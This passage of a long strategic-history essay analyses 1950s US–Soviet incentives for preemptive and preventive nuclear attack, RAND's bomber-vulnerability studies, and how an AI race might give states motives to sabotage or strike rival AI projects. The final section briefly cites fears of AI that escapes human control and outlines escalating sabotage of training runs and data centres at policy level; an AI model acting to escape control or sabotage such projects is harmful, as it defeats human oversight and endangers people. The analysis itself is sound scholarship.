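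With a at 0.1 and b at 0.6, p is 25 percent. With b at 0.85, it is 67 percent, which is above the 50 percent threshold from the earlier example. Neither country has become more hostile, since a is the same in both cases. If both countries' estimates start at 10 percent and each keeps revising in response to the other, the estimates pass 50 percent at the eighth revision when b is 0.85. In a crisis with a new intelligence report every hour, that could take less than a day.

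Nobody can measure a or b for the 1950s, and in reality b would change during a crisis. But the model helps distinguish preventive war from plans to strike on warning, which are easy to confuse. Preventive war corresponds to a large a, while plans to strike on warning raise b. Bombers parked in the open also raise b. A government that would attack only after bombs had fallen on it would have a b close to zero, however much it feared its enemy.

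### The Soviet argument for forestalling an attack

The feedback also depended on the Soviet Union being willing to strike on warning. In December 1954 the State Department feared that Soviet leaders might feel driven to start a war, and within months Soviet marshals were writing about surprise attack in a new way.

Stalin's doctrine had given surprise little weight. In February 1942 he wrote that the outcome of the war would no longer depend on surprise, but on "constantly operating factors" such as the strength of the rear and the morale of the army. He was encouraging a country that had survived the German invasion, and later writers turned his remark into a general law of war. Under this doctrine, the Soviet Union expected to absorb the first blow and win a long war, so it had little need to preempt.

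Soviet officers began to question this after Stalin's death. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US agency that monitored foreign media, followed the debate in *Politics and Doctrinal Differences Among the Soviet Military Elite* (1955). In October 1953 an article in *Military Thought*, a journal with restricted circulation, warned that new weapons had made surprise attack more dangerous. In February 1955 Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that being able to answer a blow with a blow was "not enough" and that a threatened country also had to deprive the aggressor of surprise.

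Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov, a tank commander, made the fullest case. That March, he argued in *Red Star*, the army newspaper, that a surprise attack could decide a war under certain conditions. In *Military Thought* he had favoured using Soviet strikes to forestall an enemy's surprise attack. Marshal Ivan Bagramyan wrote in May that Soviet forces must "nip in the bud" any attempt at a sudden attack.

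Other marshals were less willing to give up the old doctrine. Marshal Alexander Vasilevsky, a former defence minister, accepted that surprise had become more important, but he wrote as if the Soviet Union could still absorb a surprise attack and recover. Sokolovsky's wording was also vague and did not necessarily mean a Soviet first strike, since better radar or dispersed airfields might deprive an attacker of surprise too. The American analysts suspected that he and Vasilevsky were partly arguing about whether bombers or ground forces should get more money. They also thought Moscow had probably allowed the articles to be published to warn that some Western actions might require the Soviet Union to attack.

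Herbert Dinerstein, a RAND specialist on Soviet strategy, went further, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1958 that the Soviet Union had officially adopted a strategy of preemption in 1955. General Vladimir Kurasov denied this in *Red Star* that April. Dinerstein translated the reply and added notes, which are in a CIA file released as *Letter to Major General James H. Walsh from Allen W. Dulles* (1958). He noticed that Kurasov used "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably and condemned both, though *Military Thought* had carefully distinguished them. He concluded that Kurasov knew the difference and was blurring it for propaganda, but thought the Soviet Union might well be sincere in disclaiming preventive war.

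Kurasov's article was propaganda, but it shows how American words and actions could look from Moscow. He quoted American writers who had discussed striking first and complained that the United States had repeatedly sent bombers carrying hydrogen bombs towards the Soviet Union. An American officer could have made a similar case against the Soviet Union by quoting Rotmistrov.

Later evidence suggests that Dinerstein overstated how settled the policy was. The CIA (1962) reported that Moscow had disavowed preemption, while Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky and others hinted strongly that the country needed it. Its analysts thought these men might be arguing for a change in policy. They would hardly have needed to do so if preemption had been settled official policy since 1955. *Certain Questions of the Development of Soviet Military Art*, by two Soviet generals and a colonel (Kolganov, Lototskiy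 and Vnotchenko, 1977), describes 1953 to 1960 as a period of fundamental reorganisation in which the later doctrine took shape only at the end.

According to the CIA (1959), the revised Soviet doctrine of 1955 held that neither surprise nor weapons of mass destruction alone could defeat a strong, well-prepared opponent. Soviet officers had reason to want to strike first, but they still expected a long war to follow.

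### What the Soviet Union could actually do

The Soviet Union had little ability to carry out such a strike on the United States. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a dissertation on how nuclear rivals judged their own vulnerability, Milne (2017) estimates that in the mid-1950s it had around 50 bombers that could reach the continental United States, all on one-way flights. The United States had almost 2,000 that could attack Soviet territory. Soviet planners did not calculate the likely results of a nuclear exchange under Stalin or for years after his death, so the marshals who wanted to forestall an American attack probably had no good estimate of how much damage this would prevent.

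The Soviet Union could do more against SAC's overseas bases. According to Milne, the American bomber force depended on more than 80 foreign operating and staging bases, many of them much closer to Soviet airfields than the American mainland was. Holloway argues that preemption would have let the Soviet Union blunt an American attack by destroying these forward forces. That gave Soviet leaders a reason to go first, but many SAC bombers would have remained in the United States. American plans threatened almost every major Soviet city, so even a successful strike on the overseas bases would probably have left the Soviet Union facing catastrophe. F would have been close to S, and Soviet leaders would have needed to be nearly certain of an American attack before striking first.

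Scholars disagree about whether the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Milne notes that some think it clearly could have, while others think American bombs were too few and too weak to give planners much confidence. The second view fits 1950 better than 1955, when the American stockpile was far larger and included hydrogen bombs.

### Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait

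The crises of 1950 to 1956 provide a limited test of this feedback. If it was strong, Soviet forces should have reacted to American bomber deployments with their own alerts, and American forces should then have reacted to those alerts.

The first test came in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded the South. Truman sent B-29s able to carry atomic bombs to Britain and Guam, partly to show resolve and partly to prepare for a wider war. According to PBS, the decision to send a bomb wing to Guam "as an atomic task force immediately" was made on 1 August. Ten B-29s set out with unarmed atomic bombs, and one crashed on take-off near San Francisco on 5 August. Holloway writes that the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the PBS account if "unarmed" means that the bombs lacked their nuclear cores, as it probably does. The bombers on Guam soon left.

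Stalin showed no sign of taking the deployment to mean an imminent attack on the Soviet Union, and no spiral of alerts followed. He told Mao Zedong that the United States was not ready for a "big war" and urged China to enter the fighting in Korea. Some Chinese leaders feared that the Americans would use the atomic bomb if they were losing. Others argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would prevent this. China entered the war that autumn despite the deployment.

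In April 1951 Truman sent B-29s to Guam again, this time with nuclear weapons, the first to go overseas since 1945. He wanted them in place in case the Soviet Union joined the Korean War, so a Soviet planner could reasonably have seen the deployment as preparation for a strike. Holloway records no Soviet alert in response, and the bombers and weapons left Guam in July, after armistice talks had begun.

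Eisenhower was more willing to consider using the bomb. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the country should consider tactical atomic weapons in Korea, and his government again sent nuclear weapons to Guam and hinted that it might use them. He later credited these threats with producing the armistice, but Holloway gives more weight to Stalin's death in March 1953. In 1954, officials discussed using nuclear weapons to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, but Eisenhower took no action and made no open threat.

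The Taiwan Strait crisis began in 1954, when Communist China shelled Jinmen and Mazu, small islands near its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. In March 1955 Eisenhower made clear he was willing to use nuclear weapons if the Communists attacked the islands. Holloway does not think Eisenhower was bluffing. The crisis ended after China said it wanted a peaceful settlement.

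Rotmistrov's article in *Red Star* appeared in the same month as Eisenhower's threat, but it was not necessarily a reply. The Soviet debate had begun in 1953, and the American analysts who followed it linked the change mainly to new weapons. The threat may have made the marshals' argument more persuasive, but their articles do not show that Soviet bombers were getting ready to fly.

### Bombers in the Arctic, November 1956

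The closest thing to an exchange of military signals came in 1956, while Soviet troops were crushing the uprising in Hungary, and Britain, France and Israel were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal. On 5 November Khrushchev threatened all three with missile attacks unless they withdrew. Holloway says Khrushchev could not have carried out the threat.

The United States was already raising the readiness of some of its forces in the region. Maloney (2026) quotes a message from Admiral Radford telling American commanders that the Joint Chiefs had taken "certain preparatory actions to improve readiness for military action". The actions supported a plan to prevent a war between Israel and the Arab states using alerts, conspicuous deployments of ships and aircraft, and mass flights over the countries involved. Soviet officers who detected an alert would have had to guess that it was meant to stop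 a regional war.

On 6 November the Joint Chiefs recommended several further steps. According to the State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone*, Eisenhower approved some of them but not a proposal to improve SAC's readiness. That decision matters because SAC was the force the Soviet Union had most reason to fear, and Khrushchev had made his threat the day before.

SAC still took part in the crisis. The historian Sean Maloney writes in *1956 B-47 Crash in Canada During Hungarian-Suez Crisis* that Khrushchev sent more than 20 bombers into the Arctic and that SAC then flew 72 there as a signal to him. One of the American aircraft, a B-47, crashed north of Thunder Bay, Ontario, that November. Eisenhower may have approved the flights after his earlier refusal, or SAC may have had the authority to fly them as an exercise.

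A Soviet move had now led to a larger American one, as the feedback model predicts. But neither government appears to have concluded that the other was about to attack. Britain stopped fighting in Egypt on 6 November, mainly because of opposition and financial pressure from Washington, while Khrushchev came away convinced that nuclear threats worked.

### How great the danger was

Four crises without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the danger was small. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through all four without one would have been about 81 percent. At 20 percent each, it would still have been about 41 percent. The record is strong evidence only against a risk of roughly 50 percent in every crisis, since the chance of avoiding war in all four would then have been about 6 percent.

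Those who think the danger was grave can point out that Holloway saw an incentive to strike first on both sides, and that both countries remembered being attacked by surprise in 1941. Schelling doubted that a government could know in advance how it would behave in a crisis. The decision might depend on who was in the room, whether a study was finished, or how an officer used delegated authority. Eisenhower's caution in November 1956 therefore did not guarantee caution in the next crisis, especially if LeMay had his own policy for what to do when he saw Soviet bombers massing.

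SAC's slowness in these years made the danger harder to judge. Air Force Magazine's *Scramble* (2015) dates SAC's standing ground alert, with armed bombers ready to leave within 15 minutes, to October 1957. Before then, it needed longer to prepare a large strike, which gave leaders more time to think. But the preparations might have been easier for Soviet agents to see and hard to tell apart from preparations for an attack.

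American superiority made a first strike more attractive to SAC and gave Soviet leaders more to fear. But the Soviet Union could do so little to SAC's home bases that this fear gave it only a weak reason to strike first, and the feedback needs both sides to react. If the American b is 0.85 and the Soviet b only 0.1, with a still at 0.1 for each, the chance of a Soviet attack settles at 12 percent and the chance of an American one at 20 percent. These figures are invented, and high, but they show how a weak reaction on one side can stop a spiral even if the other side reacts strongly.

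Political caution also helped prevent the feared spiral. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Khrushchev later recalled going home encouraged that his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them. Holloway thinks each leader now knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the others knew it too. In his view, this shared knowledge, the difficulty of getting reliable warning and the expectation of retaliation together explain why the spiral never happened.

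This explanation fits 1956 better than Korea or the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, both of which came before the summit. In Korea, the more important restraint was probably that neither Truman nor Stalin wanted a larger war. Shared horror of nuclear war could reassure Khrushchev that Eisenhower would not launch an unprovoked attack, but not that he would hold back if he thought Soviet bombers were about to take off.

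No American president is known to have faced that last question in a crisis between 1950 and 1956. The fighting was over Korea, small Chinese islands and the Suez Canal, and neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have had convincing evidence of an imminent attack on its own territory. The danger was probably small, mostly because these crises never reached the point at which SAC's plans would have mattered. A believable report of Soviet crews loading bombs would have been far more dangerous than anything that happened in those years.

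Soviet weakness also gave only temporary protection. Once the Soviet Union could destroy much of SAC at its home bases, its leaders would have more to gain from acting on their fears. In the toy model, raising the Soviet b from 0.1 to the American 0.85 takes the chance of attack on each side back up to 67 percent.

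## What weakened the incentive to strike first

Soviet leaders had little reason to attack SAC if most of its bombers would survive and retaliate. In the earlier example, the threshold for preemption, F/S, was 40/80, or 50 percent. If the enemy protects its bombers so well that an attacker would lose 76 million people instead of 40 million, the threshold rises to 95 percent, and few intelligence reports could justify that much confidence that the enemy is about to attack.

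Protecting one country's bombers mostly changes the other country's calculation, so safer American bombers raised the Soviet F, while raising the American F required safer Soviet bombers. Safer American bombers did help the United States directly, though, by allowing it to wait for better evidence. LeMay wanted to move early partly because he expected to lose SAC on the ground if he waited.

### Where to keep the bombers

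In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND to study SAC's bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the study, and Vandenberg had it sped up the next year. The full report, R-266, came out in April 1954.

SAC had planned to fight in 1956 mainly with about 1,600 B-47s, which could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the American bases. SAC therefore meant to move nearly all its medium bombers overseas once war began, where they would have spent several days before their first strike. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways of covering the distance.

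| Where the bombers operate from | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the Soviets used 30 bombs on them, but as costly as air refuelling if they used 120 |
| Overseas bases farther back | The worst choice, with longer flights and little extra safety |
| The United States, refuelling in the air | Safer, but a bombing campaign cost about 3.2 times as much as with ground refuelling |
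| The United States, refuelling on the ground overseas | The cheapest, and much less vulnerable than operating from overseas bases |

The study estimated that even at bases in the United States, a surprise attack with 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would be under 20 percent. Crews overseas would seldom have that much warning, partly because five-sixths of the bases there were within 100 miles of the sea. Under the preferred system, a bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory, and SAC would vary which bases it used.

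Wohlstetter and colleagues also wanted SAC to separate its plan for evacuating bombers from its plan for attacking. The existing evacuation plan sent bombers straight overseas with their war equipment if there was time. They argued that saving the bombers should come first. The change would also have made a false alarm less dangerous, because bombers scattering to other American airfields look less like an attack than bombers heading for Morocco.

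By the time the report appeared, the Air Force had already begun planning to keep some B-47 wings at home and refuel them overseas. RAND had been briefing Air Force officers since 1953, so the study may have contributed to the change, but SAC also had its own reasons. LeMay's 1955 decision to keep ninety B-47s in the United States followed the same logic.

The study implied that blunting would be difficult. If SAC could save its bombers by flying them away on warning, so could the Soviet Union, whose airfields lay deep behind its radar. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected SAC to destroy the main industrial targets, which were much easier to hit, before it had destroyed much of the Soviet atomic force.

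### SAC under attack

The basing study dealt with bombers. The same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that SAC's defences would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which could arrive with essentially no warning. The second large study, R-290, published as RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), covered both bombers and missiles. The table gives four of the attacks it examined.

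| Year | Soviet first wave | Result for SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 148 bombers, flying low and avoiding radar | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
| 1956 | 56 long-range bombers, mostly flying singly | 86 percent of bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1961 | 300 long-range bombers, flying around the northern radar line | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers lost if none were on alert |
| 1961 | 250 intercontinental missiles | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged, even with a third of SAC on 15-minute alert |

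RAND's analysts overestimated Soviet strength for 1956, though they believed their estimates were low to reasonable. The first attack needed about 50 intercontinental bombers and the second needed 56, but Norris and Cochran later estimated that the Soviet Union had only 40 at the end of that year. The first attack also used about 100 Tu-4s on one-way flights, whose crews hoped to reach Mexico or meet submarines. The threat in 1956 was therefore much smaller than it appears in the table. The figures are more useful as a warning of what a larger Soviet force could do if SAC stayed as it was.

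RAND considered preemption as a remedy and rejected it. Deciding to attack would take time and wide consultation, and the secret might leak. SAC would also need protection from a Soviet strike while it prepared. Above all, a large but unprotected SAC gave the enemy a strong reason to attack, because "he could win if and only if he struck first."

The analysts instead recommended about fifty measures costing $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. About half the money would pay for measures, mainly concrete shelters, that raised the number of bombers or missiles an attacker would need. The rest would improve warning, get aircraft away faster, and help them land elsewhere, refuel and strike back. RAND estimated that with all these measures in place, more than 80 percent of the bombers would survive an attack in 1961.

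RAND estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy or damage 80 percent of an unprotected SAC with 250 missiles of the kind expected in 1960, but would need 16,800 if SAC had shelters able to withstand 200 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. SAC never built such shelters for its bombers, but the Air Force did put its Minuteman missiles in underground silos. In an essay in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Alain Enthoven, a former RAND analyst and Pentagon official, credits RAND's work for the use of silos and writes that Eisenhower's government accepted many of Wohlstetter's proposals for making SAC less vulnerable.

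### Why totals were the wrong measure

Wohlstetter took the argument to a wider audience in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which he finished in late 1958 and which *Foreign Affairs* published in shortened form the following January. He argued that deterrence was not automatic, although many people then believed that hydrogen bombs had made a general war almost impossible. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had written that, if so, the West should ask how little effort it needed to keep things that way. Wohlstetter replied that a country needs forces that can survive the first blow, receive an order to retaliate and get through the enemy's defences, and that comparing the two sides' arsenals before a war does not show whether it has such forces.

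R-290 had already quantified the point by comparing spending the $3.4 billion on protection with spending it on 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers. With the extra aircraft, Soviet missiles would have to hit 61 bases instead of 55. After a joint attack by missiles and bombers, with no American aircraft on alert, the larger SAC could destroy at most 8 percent of its targets in Soviet cities, while the protected SAC could destroy 85 percent.

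RAND argued that Soviet leaders might risk a first strike even though it had to work almost perfectly. Five percent of SAC's 1,470 bombers at the end of 1956 would have been about 74 aircraft, enough to devastate the largest Soviet cities. But RAND expected most of the surviving bombers to lack bombs or combat-ready crews, and it noted that governments sometimes gamble. In November 1941, American staff officers thought Japan would not attack because the hazards were too great. Japanese planners were then debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60, and they went ahead.

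Wohlstetter was right about what deterrence required but probably exaggerated how delicate the balance was. A Soviet leader could not have known that so few American bombers would be ready, and he had far fewer long-range bombers than RAND supposed. Wohlstetter's argument is strongest for the kind of crisis Ellsberg described, when a leader might accept odds that he would reject in calmer times.

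### The Killian panel's timetable

In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study how technology could reduce the danger of surprise attack. Its report of February 1955 forecast how the balance with the Soviet Union would change. In the first period, until about 1956 or 1957, the United States was ahead but open to surprise attack. In the second, until sometime between 1958 and 1960, it would have a great advantage and be less vulnerable. A transition would follow, and then, perhaps within ten years, a period in which an attack by either side would ruin both.

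When Eisenhower's advisers discussed the report on 4 August 1955, they did not treat this timetable as an argument for war in the second period, as Kenney could have done. According to the National Security Council (1955) record, Harold Stassen, who advised on disarmament, took the panel to mean that the Soviets would be easier to deal with while they knew they were weaker, not that the United States should use its lead "for military purposes". Eisenhower compared this to negotiating from strength. Sprague then told them that the second period might end in late 1958 rather than 1960. Acting on the panel's recommendations, the Council asked for a briefing on SAC's vulnerability, a study by the Office of Defense Mobilization of how officials should turn a warning into action, and a Defense Department report by December on its plans for a missile with a range of 1,500 miles.

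Dulles and General Twining of the Air Force doubted that the United States could count on foreign bases for such a missile. The panel had suggested considering ships as well as land bases, and ships would avoid the problem. Eisenhower wanted a few missiles as a deterrent but saw no point in preparing to exchange thousands. If the two countries could each fire 1,000 a day, he said, he personally would want to "take off for the Argentine".

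### Alert, dispersal, photographs and submarines

In 1956 SAC kept no bombers ready for immediate combat, and its readiness had been no better in 1954. It began its standing ground alert in October 1957 and had about a third of its aircraft on alert by 1960. In R-290's hypothetical 1961 attack by 300 bombers, with a third of SAC on 15-minute alert, almost all of that third would escape and almost all the rest would be lost. If the alert crews needed an hour, at most 15 percent of the force would escape ready to fight. Alert was much less reliable against missiles, because nobody could count on 15 minutes of clear warning.

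Dispersal took effect more slowly. SAC had 29 bomber bases in the United States in 1956 and planned to have 55 by 1962. RAND's smallest attack assigned two aircraft to each base, so the same attack on 55 bases would take 110 aircraft. That was still a small raid, but the additional aircraft made it more likely to be noticed. RAND did not think dispersal alone would be enough, even with 330 bases, because the Soviet Union could build bombs faster than the United States could build airfields.

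Overhead reconnaissance reduced American fears of falling behind. Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane on 24 November 1954, the day Radford and Dulles argued over the shrinking American lead. Scientists on Killian's panel had urged him to build it. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union began on 4 July 1956 and ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes. That August an American satellite returned its first film. Photographs helped dispel fears of a bomber gap and then of a missile gap. By September 1961 American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

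Good photographs therefore weakened the case for preventive war, which had always relied on alarming forecasts, but they did not clearly weaken the case for preemption. LeMay had worried about airfields he could not find. SAC could now find more of them, so a first strike might work better and the American F might fall. A photograph of a bomber on a runway also gives little idea of what its crew will do. Wohlstetter made this objection to "open skies", Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, writing that no camera could "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet".

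The missile submarine came closest to removing the incentive to strike first. The USS *George Washington* left on its first patrol in November 1960 with 16 Polaris missiles, each with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles. The Soviet navy had little chance of finding the submarine, so its captain did not need to fire on warning, and a president could wait until he was sure what had happened. The early Polaris was also too inaccurate to pose much threat to well-protected missiles. It therefore made a Soviet first strike considerably less attractive without making an American one much more so. But at first only one or two of these submarines were at sea, and SAC's bombers still made up most of the American force.

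### What protection left in place

Bombers that can take off within 15 minutes to escape an attack can also launch one just as quickly. RAND recommended the alert mainly to help the bombers survive, but the same report called it important to be able to launch "a quick first strike against Soviet bases". RAND also recognised that unusual Soviet activity might only mean that the Soviet Union was preparing for an American attack. A Soviet analyst watching SAC would have had the same difficulty. A permanent alert is probably less frightening than a sudden one, since the bombers look much the same on a quiet day as in a crisis, but it leaves the enemy less time to react.

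SAC tried to make false alarms safer with a procedure called "fail-safe". Bombers that took off on an uncertain warning would turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. Wohlstetter preferred this to sending them off with orders to attack unless recalled, because under such orders one broken radio could have started a war. But the procedure reassured Americans more than it reassured the Soviets, who could not know whether an approaching bomber would turn around. In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations about American bombers flying towards its territory over the Arctic.

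Experts from five Western and five Communist countries met in Geneva that November to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how to inspect and observe each other's forces. The Soviet side also wanted to discuss political measures, including cuts in forces and limits on bomber flights. The talks ended on 18 December without agreement. Wohlstetter thought inspection might help a little, but he had warned just before the meeting that it could not replace protected forces, since an attack could be disguised as a routine training flight until it was too late.

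Planning for a first strike also continued. In 1960 Eisenhower ordered the armed services to combine their nuclear plans, which produced SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan. According to *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (Wyrick, 2016), it called for thousands of nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, China and the other Communist countries. SIOP-62 could be used in retaliation, but it also had a preemptive option, in which American forces would attack on strategic warning. With enough time to prepare, SAC could send its whole force instead of only the part on alert.

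General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed President Kennedy on SIOP-62 on 13 September 1961. He told Kennedy that even if the United States struck first, some Soviet nuclear weapons would probably reach it. Wyrick writes that Kennedy rejected the plan as too inflexible to use.

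## Whether an AI race gives states a motive to attack early

After 1961, silos and missile submarines made a disarming first strike even harder, and the largest nuclear powers have since mostly assumed in their planning that they cannot disarm one another. Some writers on artificial intelligence think advanced AI could make this assumption false.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The first country to build it might be able to find its enemies' submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. It would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower its rivals without suffering unacceptable retaliation. A government that expected a rival to gain this advantage might prefer to sabotage the rival's AI projects, or go to war, while it still could.

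Such an attack would be preventive, though writers on AI often call it "preemptive". The American officers made the opposite mistake when they called preemptive attacks "preventive war" too.

### Who would feel the pressure

In 1950 the calls for an early war came from the United States, which was ahead. Kenney feared that the Soviet Union would catch up. In most AI scenarios, the country that is behind is under pressure to attack early. Today that country is usually China, whose leaders would fear a defeat they could never reverse. They would have a stronger motive than Kenney had, but less ability to act on it. The United States of 1950 could have attacked an enemy with about five atomic bombs and no good way to deliver them to America, while China would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

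Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country lagging in a race for superintelligence might attack. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, as Americans who want their country to race for it believe, and ask what else would follow. The technology would have to raise military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Chinese leaders who believed this about an American project would see it as a threat to their country's survival, and would have to act before it was finished because afterwards they could no longer deter anything.

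An attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which might be as bad as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that the attack could be limited. Cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons might destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. Chinese leaders might gamble that Washington would not start a nuclear war over the loss of those facilities. A non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely because it looks safer. The paper also cites a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But people who play such a game already accept that superintelligence matters, and real leaders may not.

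China could also steal the American research instead of bombing it, and successful theft would shrink the American lead. If American security prevented this, China would have more reason to attack. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, where one strike can do more damage, whereas RAND recommended dispersing SAC's bombers.

Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, so the country would have no need to race. The country might deceive its rivals about its progress, but this would be hard because data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are visible. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. This third situation is probably the closest to that of late 2026, and Katzke and Futerman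 dislike it because such a close race leaves no time for safety work.

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. A state protecting its lead is much closer to the position of the United States in 1950. A country that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might have better weapons to attack with, while a country that was behind would be relying on a forecast.

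Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in a later version of the RAND study: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. These are close to the terms in the inequality for preventive war. RAND thought an attack was most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected those changes to come fast and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted that people who persuade governments to take powerful AI seriously may also be making those governments readier to attack.

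American analysts have begun to publicly discuss an attack by the country leading the AI race. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials hold an exercise to rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI hazards, describes the report as suggesting military strikes and says that many people called the idea reckless. The recommendation is milder than that, since officials might well conclude from the exercise that intervening would be a mistake. *Superpowers and AGI* also expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If so, an early attack would prevent much less harm than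 its advocates suppose.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) argued that the motive to attack could be a source of stability. They called their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They argued that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could overpower it or escape human control, so each would threaten to disable any project that seemed to be heading that way. If every government knew this, they reasoned, none would try for a monopoly.

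The threatened measures escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying to learn how far its rival had got. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as malware that spoils a *training run*, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could attack openly through computer networks, for instance by cutting off a data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres.

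Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction rested on second-strike forces, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM requires each side's data centres to stay vulnerable and each side to stay ready to attack the other's. That is closer to the position of the US Strategic Air Command and the Soviet air force in 1955 than to that of two fleets of missile submarines.

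Mazarr, who works at RAND, also doubts the threat. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat could encourage a country to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

Other critics focus on what would trigger a response. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack clearly crosses a line, whereas AI development has no comparable moment. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, sets out conditions for successful deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet these conditions.

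In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right stabilising measures could make this impulse safer. This is a fair reply to people who object to such threats on principle, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who thinks the threats would not work. The original proposal partly addresses his point about hundreds of targets, because it leaves bombing until last and malware can disrupt a training run without missiles.

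But options less violent than a missile strike may not remain available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence than Mazarr is, because it would slow both countries down. They warn, though, that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible, and that leading projects might become very resistant to cyberattack. The only threat left would then be a missile strike, which they call "dangerously unstable". A country that took reasonable precautions against spies and hackers would therefore push its rival towards a missile strike.

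Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. When the two countries choose only once, they end up sabotaging each other. This supports the prediction that states would turn to sabotage, but it counts against MAIM as deterrence, which succeeds only if nobody has to carry out the threat. Later versions of the game add the option of a preemptive strike.

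Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with each side able to check that the other was keeping it. They think the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does and race if the other races. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. (The table in the paper has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round.) If t is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

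10 × t > 2 × t + 1 × (1 − t)

which means that t need only exceed about 11 percent. The result depends heavily on the 2. Someone who expected a lone racer to dominate the world, and valued that at 9, would need a 50 percent chance. The paper justifies the low figure by arguing that the winner would probably face a war, lose control of its own creation or see its democracy collapse, so a government that dismisses those dangers has little reason to accept the model.

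Mazarr proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay nearly level, and make their infrastructure hard to knock out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States invest in a more resilient AI industry, whatever course the technology takes. In 1956, RAND similarly recommended concrete shelters for SAC over a plan to strike first.

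The comparison is imperfect because sheltered bombers can sit idle until a state needs them to retaliate, while a sheltered data centre lets the state keep developing the system its rival fears. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, which may be enough to prevent one, but it doesn't remove the rival's fear, and it gives the rival a reason to strike before the shelters are finished.

### Reasons to doubt an attack

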